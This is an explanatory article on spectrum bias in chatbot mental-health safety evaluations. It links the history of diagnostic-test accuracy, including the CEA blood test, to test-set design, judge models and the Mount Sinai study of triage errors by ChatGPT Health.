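# Spectrum bias in chatbot safety evaluations: when tests include too few severely ill users

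## How the mix of users in a test set changes its score

Spectrum bias is an error in a test's measured accuracy that arises when the cases in a study differ in severity or type from the cases the test will be used on. Medical researchers first described it in 1978. In the version they know best, a test looks accurate because the study compared very ill patients with very healthy people. The same arithmetic applies when developers and researchers test how chatbots respond to people in psychosis, mania or a suicidal crisis, because these tests usually produce a score by averaging over cases that someone chose.

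People in acute crisis make up a small share of chatbot users, so a random sample of conversations contains few of them. Published test sets can have the same gap. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) sorted 18,707 consumer questions from six public health benchmarks (shared sets of test items used to compare models). They found that 73 mentioned suicidal ideation and 36 mentioned self-harm, together under 0.7% of the total. Most of the 73 came from a collection of forum posts, and only nine came from the newer benchmarks built on dialogue and wearable-device data. A chatbot could fail all of these questions and lose less than one percentage point overall. Rajkomar and colleagues argue that nobody can use these benchmarks to find out whether models do worse on the missing cases, but they do not claim that models do.

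### What a chatbot safety evaluation consists of

A chatbot evaluation needs an input, a standard for judging the response, and a grader to apply that standard. The simplest input is a single written prompt. Many recent evaluations instead use a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play a person with a given condition and talk with the chatbot over many turns. The standard is a written rubric that lists what a good or harmful response contains. Clinicians can grade by hand, but they are slow and expensive, so most evaluations use a second language model, called a judge model, to grade the conversation against the rubric.

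*VERA-MH* is an open-source evaluation of how chatbots handle suicide risk. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) recommend running 100 invented personas through two conversations each, with up to 30 turns per conversation. A judge model then answers up to 35 short questions about each conversation. Its answers produce ratings on five dimensions, among them whether the chatbot detected a potential risk, whether it asked about that risk, and whether it guided the user to human care. Clinicians set the mix of personas at 30% high risk, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% no risk. That mix is reasonable, but a different one would have given the same chatbot different results.

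The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) defines psychosis in *Understanding Psychosis* as a collection of symptoms involving some loss of contact with reality, typically delusions (false beliefs) and hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that others do not). Mania is a period of unusually elevated or irritable mood with a marked increase in activity, and NIMH's *Bipolar Disorder* lists racing thoughts and a reduced need for sleep among its symptoms. Passive suicidal ideation is a wish to be dead without thoughts of killing oneself. Active suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, ranging from general thoughts to thoughts with intent and a plan. *Predicting Next‐Day Passive Suicidal Ideation in At‐Risk Youth* (Kentopp, Francisco and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and adds that the passive form is also a significant risk factor for suicidal behavior, although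 clinicians generally regard it as less severe.

### The medical terms

A study of a medical test compares the test's results with a reference standard, which *STARD 2015*, a reporting checklist for such studies, defines as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015). Researchers treat the result of this method, which may be a biopsy or the judgment of a panel of clinicians, as the true answer. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test detects. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears.

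A test's measured accuracy depends on who is tested. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain why in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases lie on a continuum, every test has some error, and the people a test misclassifies are mostly those near the cut-off. A study with few borderline patients therefore overstates the test's accuracy. They give the example of a hypothetical pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic, where the women are either definitely pregnant or very probably not. The test would do worse in the wider community, where some women would be in the first weeks of pregnancy.

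Specificity depends in the same way on who the healthy people are. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) discusses a blood test for acute heart failure that had a specificity of 76% in emergency patients who were short of breath. The patients without acute heart failure included 72 who had a chronic heart problem but were breathless for some other reason. Excluding them would have raised the specificity to about 82%. Similarly, if all the harmless cases in a chatbot test set are requests for recipes, no chatbot will look overcautious.

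Real variation of this kind between groups is called the spectrum effect. It becomes spectrum bias when somebody applies one group's figure to another group. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical family doctor who reads two studies of the same test for bacterial infection. The first compared ear, nose and throat patients with orthopedic patients at a hospital and found a sensitivity and a specificity of 97% each. The second sampled the general population and found 72% and 92%. If one in ten of the doctor's patients has an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection on the first study's figures and 50% on the second's. The first study's figures may be correct for the hospital's patients, but the doctor would be wrong to use them for patients in the practice.

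Verification bias, by contrast, arises when the result of the test under study affects whether a case is checked against the reference standard. Kohn and colleagues give the example of headache as a sign of bleeding in the brain. In the 1980s doctors ordered a brain scan more readily when a stroke patient had a headache, so a study limited to scanned patients would have left out many people who had bleeding but no headache. Headache would then look more sensitive than it is. It would also look less specific, because the study would omit many people who had neither headache nor bleeding. A company that reviews only the conversations its own monitoring system has flagged has a similar problem.

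### Where the terms fit chatbots badly

This scheme applies to both the chatbot and the judge model, and errors by either affect the final score. The chatbot is a test for danger. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous conversations that it treats as dangerous, and its specificity is the share of safe conversations that it treats as safe. Over-refusal, which means refusing, hedging or sending crisis messages when the request was safe to answer, lowers specificity. The judge model is a test for bad responses, with clinicians as its reference standard. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared four judge models with a consensus of clinicians on an early version of VERA-MH. The judges matched 77.4% to 84.9% of the clinicians' worst-category ratings.

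The comparison with a blood test is imperfect because a blood test only has to detect something, while a chatbot also has to respond to the danger it detects. It can detect danger well and still respond badly. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) tested 125 model configurations on 200 simulated cases involving suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk. The mean score was 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgment but 79.9 for risk exploration, which includes asking questions to find out how serious a danger is. A chatbot's "pass rate" therefore depends heavily on which of the two tasks is counted. Belli and colleagues likewise warn against using their detection dimension alone as a measure of accuracy.

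Responses can also fail to different degrees. VERA-MH's rubric distinguishes best practice, responses that are suboptimal but unlikely to do harm, and responses with a high potential for harm. Whether a response passes depends on where the evaluators set the threshold, and moving it may change the results for mild and severe cases by different amounts. The rating can also depend on who gives it. When three clinicians independently rated each of 90 conversations for Bentley and colleagues, they disagreed about 25% of the time, and the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst. Their overall consistency, corrected for chance, was still 0.77, above the 0.70 that researchers commonly require.

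### The weighted average

Suppose the designers divide a test set into strata, groups of cases that they define in advance, for example by level of suicide risk. The overall score then follows from two things about each stratum:

overall pass rate = sum over strata of (share of the stratum × pass rate in the stratum)

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot A passes 99% of mild cases and 70% of severe ones. If 5% of the test cases are severe, it scores 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 70%, or 97.6%. If 50% are severe, the same chatbot scores 84.5%. A second hypothetical chatbot, B, passes 70% of mild cases and 99% of severe ones, perhaps because it responds reliably to an obvious emergency but clumsily to ordinary low mood.

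| | Mild cases passed | Severe cases passed | Score, 5% severe | Score, 50% severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 99% | 70% | 97.6% | 84.5% |
| Chatbot B | 70% | 99% | 71.5% | 84.5% |

A test set with too few severely ill users makes chatbot A look better than it is for those users, and chatbot B look worse than it is for them. The evenly split set is also misleading, because it gives both chatbots the same score although they fail different people.

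With two strata, a little algebra gives the size and the direction of the error:

error = (severe share in the test − severe share in the group of interest) × (severe pass rate − mild pass rate)

The error is zero if the test set and the group of interest have the same share of severe cases, or if the chatbot handles both kinds of case equally well. Otherwise, its sign depends on which of the two has the larger share of severe cases and which kind of case the chatbot handles better. The group of interest therefore matters as much as the test set. If 5% of real conversations are severe, the 5% set gives the correct average for all conversations, and chatbot A passes 97.6% of them. But as an estimate of chatbot A's pass rate for severely ill users, a group that is 100% severe, 97.6% is almost 28 percentage points too high. Using chatbot B's average in the same way gives an estimate that is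 too low by the same amount.

The usual warning in medicine is that a study limited to what Kohn and colleagues call the "sickest of the sick" overstates sensitivity, because severe disease is normally easier to detect. The worry about chatbots reverses both signs in the formula: test sets contain too few severe cases, and those cases are harder. Counting the cases can show whether there are too few, but whether they are harder has to be tested, and K-Bench gives only weak support for that. Vowels and colleagues report a mean overall score of 96.81 for low-severity cases and 96.38 for cases of imminent risk, so changing the balance between the two groups would move the average by less than half a point.

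That result calls for caution. The gap is an average over 125 configurations, of which only 84 did worse on imminent risk, and Vowels and colleagues caution against reading it as a uniform penalty for severity. The overall score also combines seven dimensions, most of them near the maximum, so a weakness only in risk exploration would look smaller in the total. The strata are also less distinct than the formula implies. Two clinicians on the project rating the severity of suicide risk in the same transcript agreed only 65.7% of the time, and cases placed in the wrong stratum pull the measured pass rates toward each other.

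### Severity and explicitness

Whether severe cases are hard for a chatbot probably depends on how explicit they are. Severity is how grave the harm would be if the chatbot responded badly, while explicitness is how openly the user's messages show the danger. In many medical tests the two go together, because a more advanced disease moves the measured value further from that of a healthy person. In a conversation, the user decides how much to show, so someone with intent and a plan may say so in the first message or say almost nothing. Drawing on psychiatric practice, Morrin (2026) notes in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least, while patients whose thinking is openly disorganized may pose no danger to themselves or anyone else.

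Bentley and colleagues built this distinction into their simulated users, giving each one separate levels of suicide risk and disclosure. They call low disclosure the most challenging context for detecting risk, and it also proved difficult to simulate. Clinicians who read the conversations assigned the intended risk level in 71.6% of ratings but the intended disclosure level in only 36.5%, though most of the misses were by one category. When they disagreed with the intended risk level, they nearly always rated the risk lower. The simulated users may have been too mild, or some may have concealed their risk successfully, since a well-hidden severe case looks mild in a transcript.

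The weighted average also applies within the severe stratum. For example, a chatbot might pass 98% of severe cases when the danger is explicit and 60% when the user conceals it. If 90% of the severe cases in a test set are explicit, its pass rate on severe cases is 94.2%. If half are explicit, the rate is 79%. Two evaluations of the same chatbot could therefore report pass rates for "severe" users that differ by about 15 points.

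## The carcinoembryonic antigen test and the discovery of spectrum bias

Medical researchers learned about this kind of error largely from a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that colon tumors release into the blood. Phil Gold and Samuel Freedman, working in Montreal, described the protein in 1965. They had found it in cancers of the digestive tract and in the digestive organs of human fetuses, but not in normal adult tissue, so it seemed that only cancers produced it in adults.

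Four years later their group published a method for measuring CEA in blood. Laurence and Neville (1972) report in *Foetal antigens and their role in the diagnosis and clinical management* that the level was high in 35 of 36 patients with colon or rectal cancer, a sensitivity of 97%, and became undetectable after successful surgery. Only one of about 30 patients with a cancer elsewhere in the digestive tract had a high level, and patients with other tumors or other diseases tested negative. By 1971 Gold had concluded that a positive result was virtually diagnostic of digestive cancer and that the test was suitable for screening. Gold and Goldenberg recall in *The Carcinoembryonic Antigen (CEA)* that, despite warnings, news spread that "the definitive test for bowel cancer was at hand".

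The study's weakness was its choice of patients. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett write in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* that all 36 had known, advanced cancer. Doctors could find such cancers without a blood test, but they needed one for people with early tumors and for people whose bowel symptoms might have had another cause.

### Early tumors and other illnesses

Other laboratories soon tested a wider range of people, and Laurence and Neville combined several sets of results with their own. The Dukes stages in the table describe how far a bowel cancer has spread. In stage A the cancer is still within the bowel wall, in stage B it has grown through the wall, and in stage C it has reached nearby lymph nodes.

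| Group | People with raised CEA | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer, Dukes A | 20 of 48 | 42% |
| Bowel cancer, Dukes B | 36 of 52 | 69% |
| Bowel cancer, Dukes C | 27 of 38 | 71% |
| Bowel cancer, spread to other organs | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Healthy people | 1 of 335 | 0.3% |
| Ulcerative colitis or Crohn's disease | 20 of 95 | 21% |
| Diverticulitis or peptic ulcer | 7 of 33 | 21% |
| Cirrhosis or alcoholic liver disease | 28 of 66 | 42% |
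| Alcoholic pancreatitis | 17 of 32 | 53% |

The test missed more than half of the earliest cancers, and liver disease raised antigen levels as often as an early tumor did. By the weighted average in the previous section, sensitivity would be 89% in a study made up entirely of cancers that had spread and about 55% in one split evenly between stages A and B. Specificity depended just as much on the choice of controls. It was 99.7% when the controls were healthy and 58% when they had liver disease.

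A stricter cutoff would not have fixed the test. Laurence and Neville found that levels above 40 nanograms per milliliter almost always meant cancer, but only 12% of localized colon cancers produced levels that high.

Stage may not explain the whole drop from 97%, since the test detected only 89% of even the cancers that had spread. Chance could account for the rest. If the true rate were 89%, a study of 36 patients would still find 35 or more positives roughly one time in twelve. Differences between laboratories probably also contributed. In *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system*, LeBel, Deodhar and Brown report that their first attempt at the Cleveland Clinic, with reagents that Gold supplied, detected only 65% of colorectal cancers. After technical changes and a better antiserum, they detected 46 of 56, or 82%. False positives also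 rose, and 14 of 18 patients with inflammation through the full thickness of the bowel wall now tested positive although none had cancer. Unlike some other groups, they found no relation between a tumor's stage and the CEA level.

LeBel and colleagues also tried to explain why only one of another team's 41 colitis patients had tested positive. Surgeons then found a cancer in that patient, so the result was not a false positive. LeBel and colleagues pointed out that their own patients were extremely ill and needed surgery, while most of the other team's were outpatients. If that is the reason, specificity depended on how ill the people *without* cancer were. The evidence is mixed, though, because Laurence and Neville saw no link between the severity of colitis and the CEA level.

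The test did even worse in the general population. Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, measured CEA in stored blood from 956 people aged 60 or over in an Australian farming district and checked their health records for the next four years. Twenty-four people had a cancer of a type that often raises CEA, but only six of them had tested positive, and doctors had already suspected three of those six cancers before the blood was drawn. Of the 44 people who tested positive, 38 had no such diagnosis within four years, and 15 of the 44 were heavy smokers. These figures are not directly comparable with the original 97%, since some of the cancers may not have existed when the participants gave blood, but they do show that the first study was a poor guide to screening. Jaeschke and colleagues report that doctors eventually abandoned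 CEA for diagnosis and screening and kept it for following patients with known colorectal cancer.

### Ransohoff and Feinstein's argument

David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein used CEA as one of their examples in their 1978 paper *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*. They argued that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people, either with the disease or without it. The people with the disease should include mild and early cases as well as advanced ones, and those without it should include patients with conditions that doctors could easily mistake for it, such as colitis when the disease is bowel cancer. Usher-Smith and colleagues note that Ransohoff and Feinstein never used the phrase "spectrum bias", which later writers took from their discussion.

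Doctors order tests to settle uncertain diagnoses, so a test's accuracy matters most among patients whose diagnosis is in doubt. Jaeschke and colleagues wrote, "Almost any test can distinguish the healthy from the severely affected." A study that shows only this does not establish whether the test is useful.

Too narrow a range is a particular risk in a case-control study, where researchers recruit people with the disease separately from people without it. Newman and Kohn (2020) explain in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* that researchers in such a study tend to pick people whose condition is unusually clear, because they do not start with people whose condition is unknown. Most chatbot test sets resemble case-control studies in this respect. A designer who writes one persona at high risk and another at no risk knows each persona's risk before writing the first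 message, and may make it too obvious.

The CEA studies showed the classic form of the error, in which too many advanced cases, which were easier to detect, made the sensitivity too high. If the same pattern held for chatbots, testing too few severe cases would make a chatbot look worse than it is. Newman and Kohn list this bias too, noting that the measured sensitivity is too low when the diseased group consists of the "wellest of the sick". The analogy with CEA therefore supports the worry about chatbots only if severely ill users are harder to serve than mildly ill ones.

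The argument about people without the disease holds without this condition. In chatbot tests, the counterparts of colitis patients are users who are safe but sound as if they might not be, such as a novelist writing a suicidal character or a widow describing her grief. A test set full of recipe requests would leave these users out.

### How large the error is in practice

CEA could be an extreme case. To find out how much study design usually matters, researchers have compared many published studies of the same tests. Most of these comparisons use the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

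diagnostic odds ratio = (sensitivity × specificity) / ((1 − sensitivity) × (1 − specificity))

A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. The *relative* diagnostic odds ratio is the average diagnostic odds ratio of studies with a given flaw divided by the average of studies without it. A value of 1 means the flaw makes no difference, and a value above 1 means flawed studies report higher accuracy.

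*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) analyzed 184 studies of 218 tests. The diagnostic odds ratio was 3.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) in studies that compared diseased patients with a separate control group as in studies of a single clinical population. For the test in the example, tripling the odds ratio from 16 to 48 would raise the apparent sensitivity and specificity from 80% to about 87% each. That difference could change a doctor's choice between two tests, but it is smaller than the CEA test's loss of accuracy might suggest.

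Rutjes and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2006 with a different set of studies and looked separately at those that compared severe cases with healthy controls. These studies gave the highest estimates of accuracy, with a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 4.9, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, which is compatible with either no effect or a very large one. Studies that did not enroll patients consecutively also reported higher accuracy (1.5, interval 1.0 to 2.1). Studies that selected patients by referral for the test rather than by symptoms reported lower accuracy (0.5, interval 0.3 to 0.9). One plausible explanation is that doctors had already diagnosed the obvious cases and referred the doubtful ones.

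*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that the odds ratio may miss an important bias, because a flaw that raises sensitivity and lowers specificity can leave the ratio close to 1. These comparisons are also observational, so studies that differ in their choice of patients may differ in other ways too.

Two recent meta-analyses show that the classic pattern does not always appear. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of genetic tests for tuberculosis of the spine. Excluding four studies whose control groups included people nobody suspected of having the disease barely changed the overall results. The remaining five gave a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 80%, although the sensitivity was uncertain with so few studies (interval 59% to 92%). *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*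 pooled studies of AI systems that look for dying bone tissue in images of the hip. Sensitivity was 89% and specificity 93% in the eight studies with healthy controls, compared with 95% and 96% in the four whose controls had other diseases, even though one would expect those controls to be harder to classify. The systems and images differed between the two groups of studies, so this does not prove that diseased controls were easier to classify, but it is a reason to measure accuracy with each type of control instead of assuming which is harder.

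### Why some researchers prefer "spectrum effect"

Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" because nearly every test inherently performs differently in different groups. They use a simulation to show how this variation arises even when researchers make no mistakes. Each simulated person has a true value of some trait, such as blood glucose, and anyone at 7 or above has the disease. The test measures the trait with some error. They then shift the population's average value up or down while keeping the cutoff the same.

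When the average is low, only 2.3% of people have the disease, and most of them are just above the cutoff, where a small measurement error can produce a false negative. When the average is close to the cutoff, about half of people have the disease, and many of them have values well above 7, so sensitivity is higher. Specificity is lower, because more of the healthy people are just below the cutoff. Over the full range, sensitivity and specificity vary by 30%.

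A test's measured accuracy depends on more than the share of people with the disease. In a second version, Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a population with two separate clusters, as might happen if researchers recruited patients from a hospital and controls from the community. With 20% of people diseased, the first version gives a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. The second gives 98% and 99%, because fewer people are near the cutoff.

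Real tests vary in a similar way. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of exercise testing for coronary artery disease in which a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure but by only 3.8 in those with higher. They also cite a review in which accuracy varied with disease prevalence in about one in three of 23 meta-analyses. On this view, a single sensitivity figure is incomplete even when the study is sound. Researchers should report accuracy for each subgroup, and readers should look for the subgroup that resembles their own patients.

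### Working out the direction of a bias

Kohn and colleagues wanted readers to spot a bias and also predict which way it moves the result. The table lists their predictions for the five kinds of bias they distinguish, with two entries for spectrum bias.

| Bias | How it arises | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | The test result helps to determine the "true" answer | Too high | Too high |
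| Partial verification | Positive results make the reference standard more likely, and the study omits people who never get it | Too high | Too low |
| Differential verification | Positive and negative results lead to different reference standards | Too high if the disease can clear up by itself, too low if it becomes detectable only later | Same as sensitivity |
| Imperfect reference standard | The reference standard is sometimes wrong | Too high if it tends to err on the same people as the test, too low if its errors are independent | Same as sensitivity |
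| Spectrum, narrow range of people | The sick are very sick and the well are very well | Too high | Too high |
| Spectrum, ambiguous results left out | The study drops results that are hard to classify | Usually too high | Usually too high |

Bedside ultrasound for blood clots in the leg may be an example of the last row. Two studies with a total of 146 patients found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, but they did not enroll every eligible patient, and Kohn and colleagues suspect that they left out ambiguous scans. A third study, which enrolled 183 consecutive patients and required the examiner to decide every case, found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. A chatbot evaluation could overstate accuracy in the same way if its designers dropped every conversation on which the clinicians disagreed.

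Kohn and colleagues' entry on imperfect reference standards applies to judge models, which evaluators check against clinicians. Their example is a genetic test for whooping cough. In a study of 212 patients with a persistent cough, 27 had the disease, and the genetic test detected 10 of them, a sensitivity of 37%. Growing the bacteria in a laboratory, the usual reference standard, identified only eight of the 27. The genetic test detected five of those eight, so its sensitivity appeared to be 62.5% when measured against that standard. A judge model could likewise seem more accurate than it is if it and the clinicians miss the same concealed signs of danger.

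Knowing the direction of a bias can also make a flawed study useful. Kohn and colleagues argue that if a study finds many false positives even with healthy medical students as controls, the test will have a serious problem with real patients. Similarly, a chatbot that sends crisis messages in response to recipe requests will probably do no better with a grieving user.

Case-control studies also mislead about how far to trust a positive result. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of three warning signs of an abscess near the spinal cord, with 63 patients who had an abscess and 126 who did not. Five patients with an abscess and one without had all three signs, so the study reported that a patient with all three had an 83% chance of an abscess. That figure holds only if a third of the patients being assessed have an abscess, and the researchers had set that share themselves when they chose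 how many patients to include in each group. If the true share were 1%, the chance would be about 9%. The same correction applies to a chatbot's crisis messages when severe cases are common in the test set but rare among users.

### What authors must report

Reporting standards address the problem by requiring authors to describe their participants. In the STARD 2015 checklist, Bossuyt and colleagues ask researchers to report how they identified and selected participants, and whether enrollment was consecutive, random or by convenience. They also ask for the distribution of severity among people with the condition and of other diagnoses among people without it. The last two items match the two halves of Ransohoff and Feinstein's argument. Usher-Smith and colleagues add that authors should report how accuracy varies between subgroups, centers and the people who read the results.

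In 2025, Sounderajah and colleagues published STARD-AI, an extension for AI systems that adds or modifies 18 items. Researchers who follow it describe their dataset, the AI system and how they evaluated it, and consider algorithmic bias and fairness. Both checklists are for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and a developer who publishes a chatbot's safety score may not think of the evaluation as such a study. Neither checklist prescribes a particular mix of cases. The equivalent of the two STARD items for a chatbot test set would be a count of dangerous cases at each level of severity and a count of safe cases by type, including those that resemble a crisis.

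## ChatGPT Health and the emergencies it missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Less than seven weeks later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York reported that it had failed to send patients to the emergency department in 52% of emergencies. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026), also gives the number of cases tested at each level of urgency. Those counts and the supplementary tables show that 28 of the 33 missed emergencies were versions of a single patient with asthma.

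### How the researchers tested it

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then made 16 variants of each of these 60 versions by changing four details: the patient's race and sex, whether the message included a misleading comment (such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious), and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 prompts, and the team entered each one in a new conversation.

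ChatGPT Health had to answer every prompt with a short explanation, a confidence rating and one of four urgency levels, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). It had to choose a level even if it would normally have asked a question first. Three physicians set the correct answers from clinical guidelines. They chose a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two adjacent levels for the other half. The main results come from the vignettes with a single correct level.

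| Correct level | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

ChatGPT Health was most accurate for cases of intermediate severity and least accurate for the mildest and most severe cases. In all 33 emergencies it missed, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. For patients who could have stayed at home, it usually recommended booking an appointment and never recommended going to the emergency department.

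None of the emergencies was psychiatric, so the 51.6% is not evidence about people in psychosis or suicidal crisis. The physicians placed a first episode of psychosis at level C, and they accepted either C or D for active suicidal ideation with an identified method. The first episode of psychosis and a case of passive suicidal ideation were the only psychiatric scenarios in the main test with a single correct level. In 64 responses to these two scenarios, ChatGPT Health chose the correct level 52 times, a level that was too low once, and one that was too high 11 times.

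### The same severity, very different miss rates

The study's supplementary tables list the misses for each emergency, including four textbook emergencies that the researchers tested separately: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

| Emergency | Missed, symptoms only | Missed, with findings | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
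| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 5 of 32 (15.6%) |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 (0%) |
| All six | 15 of 96 | 18 of 96 | 33 of 192 (17.2%) |

The asthma patient was a 36-year-old who was still wheezing after using a rescue inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health often described the warning signs correctly but then played them down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The other patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. ChatGPT Health sent 27 of the 32 versions of that patient to the emergency department and described the laboratory results or vital signs as reassuring in the other five. Healthcare Brew (2026) missed this difference between the two conditions and reported that the chatbot did not tell patients with either one to go to the hospital.

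The headline miss rate is a weighted average, as described in the first section, with half its weight on asthma and half on ketoacidosis. It would have been 87.5% with asthma alone, 17.2% with equal weight on all six emergencies, and zero with the textbook cases alone. All these cases belong at level D, so a test set with the right number of cases at each level of urgency could still have produced any of these rates.

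Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of urgency levels in the test cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an overall accuracy of 89% but warns readers to interpret it in light of the case mix, because half of the 50 vignettes required emergency care. A model that always recommended the emergency department would have scored 50%.

The lower figure of 17% is not the true miss rate either. Textbook emergencies make up two thirds of its weight, a share that was not chosen to match the people who use ChatGPT Health. The researchers also ran the textbook cases on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and told reviewers that OpenAI might have changed the model in between.

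The asthma attack may also deserve more weight. One reviewer of the study pointed out that people in an emergency are more likely to call emergency services than to ask a chatbot. If that is mainly true of people with obvious emergencies, those who do ask will tend to have conditions that are getting worse but do not yet look like emergencies. The original 51.6% could then be closer to what users experience than 17%. The main ChatGPT Health test included no obvious emergencies, which is the opposite of the imbalance in the study that made the carcinoembryonic antigen test look accurate, where all the cancers were advanced.

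The asthma result also depends heavily on the physicians' label. For 12 other scenarios, they accepted either C or D. ChatGPT Health gave one of those answers in 99.5% of responses and chose C, the less urgent one, 72.7% of the time. The same general preference for C counted as a dangerous error in the asthma scenario. If the physicians had accepted C for asthma too, all 28 misses would have disappeared, and ketoacidosis would have been the only clear emergency in the main test, with a miss rate of 15.6%.

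### Why 64 responses were not 64 tests

One reviewer noted in the study's peer review file that the emergencies covered only two conditions and that the variations had little effect on the answers. In that case, the reviewer wrote, "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this problem:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of responses, m is the number of responses per scenario, and ρ measures how much more alike responses to the same scenario are than responses to different ones. Every response counts in full if ρ is 0, and all the responses to a scenario count as one if ρ is 1.

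The emergency results have n = 64 responses, with m = 32 for each of the two scenarios, and the difference between the scenarios' miss rates gives a ρ of about 0.67. The effective sample size is therefore 64 / (1 + 31 × 0.67), or about three. A 95% confidence interval around the overall miss rate of 51.6% would run from about 40% to 63% if all 64 responses were independent, but from roughly 13% to 88% with only three independent responses. The wider interval is itself only a rough guide, because two scenarios are too few to estimate ρ well.

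Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for the clustering when they tested the effects of race, sex and the other details. The variants suit that purpose because each vignette serves as its own comparison. In the vignettes with two acceptable answers, for example, misleading comments raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. More variants would have made such comparisons more precise, but a better estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies would have required testing more emergencies.

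*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used the opposite design. Its main test presented 28 different psychiatric emergencies once to each chatbot. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. That interval allows for similarities between trials that share a type of case or a chatbot. Treating all 415 trials as independent would narrow it to about 3.7% to 8.2%.

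They also found the reverse of the ChatGPT Health pattern. Accuracy was 94.4% for emergencies and 19.6% for cases that needed an assessment within a week, and 763 of the 786 errors overstated the urgency. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to overstate urgency the most, so their low miss rates partly reflect a tendency to recommend urgent care in general. Differences in the models, cases and definitions of the urgency levels could all have contributed to the contrast with ChatGPT Health.

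The 23 misses still resemble the asthma case. The chatbots often recognized that the person was deteriorating badly, but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because there was no active suicidal intent, current violence or other familiar sign of an emergency. The 5.5% figure applies only to messages that the researchers designed to contain everything needed for the decision, with a median length of 564 words. The test did not measure how the chatbots respond when a person conceals the danger.

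### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can show a banner below its answer that reads "Help is available" and links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. The main test included a patient with suicidal thoughts and an identified method. The banner appeared in all 16 variants that gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. After a reviewer asked for more cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues added five scenarios about suicidal ideation to the two from the main test, for a total of seven scenarios, or 14 vignettes.

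| Risk category | Vignettes that triggered the banner | Responses with the banner |
|---|---|---|
| Active ideation, method identified | 1 of 6 | 16 of 96 (17%) |
| Active ideation, no method identified | 2 of 6 | 23 of 96 (24%) |
| Passive ideation | 1 of 2 | 2 of 32 (6%) |
| Total | 4 of 14 | 41 of 224 (18%) |

In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the counts do not show a consistent inversion. The banner appeared most often in the middle category and least often in the lowest, and all 23 responses in the middle category came from one scenario. The researchers told the reviewers in their reply that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and either clinical severity or the presence of laboratory results.

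The categories are also uncertain, because the scenario that produced the 23 banners has "passive suicidal ideation" in its title but the table lists it as active. Counting it as passive would make the banner rate 17% for active ideation with a method, zero for active ideation without one and 39% for passive ideation.

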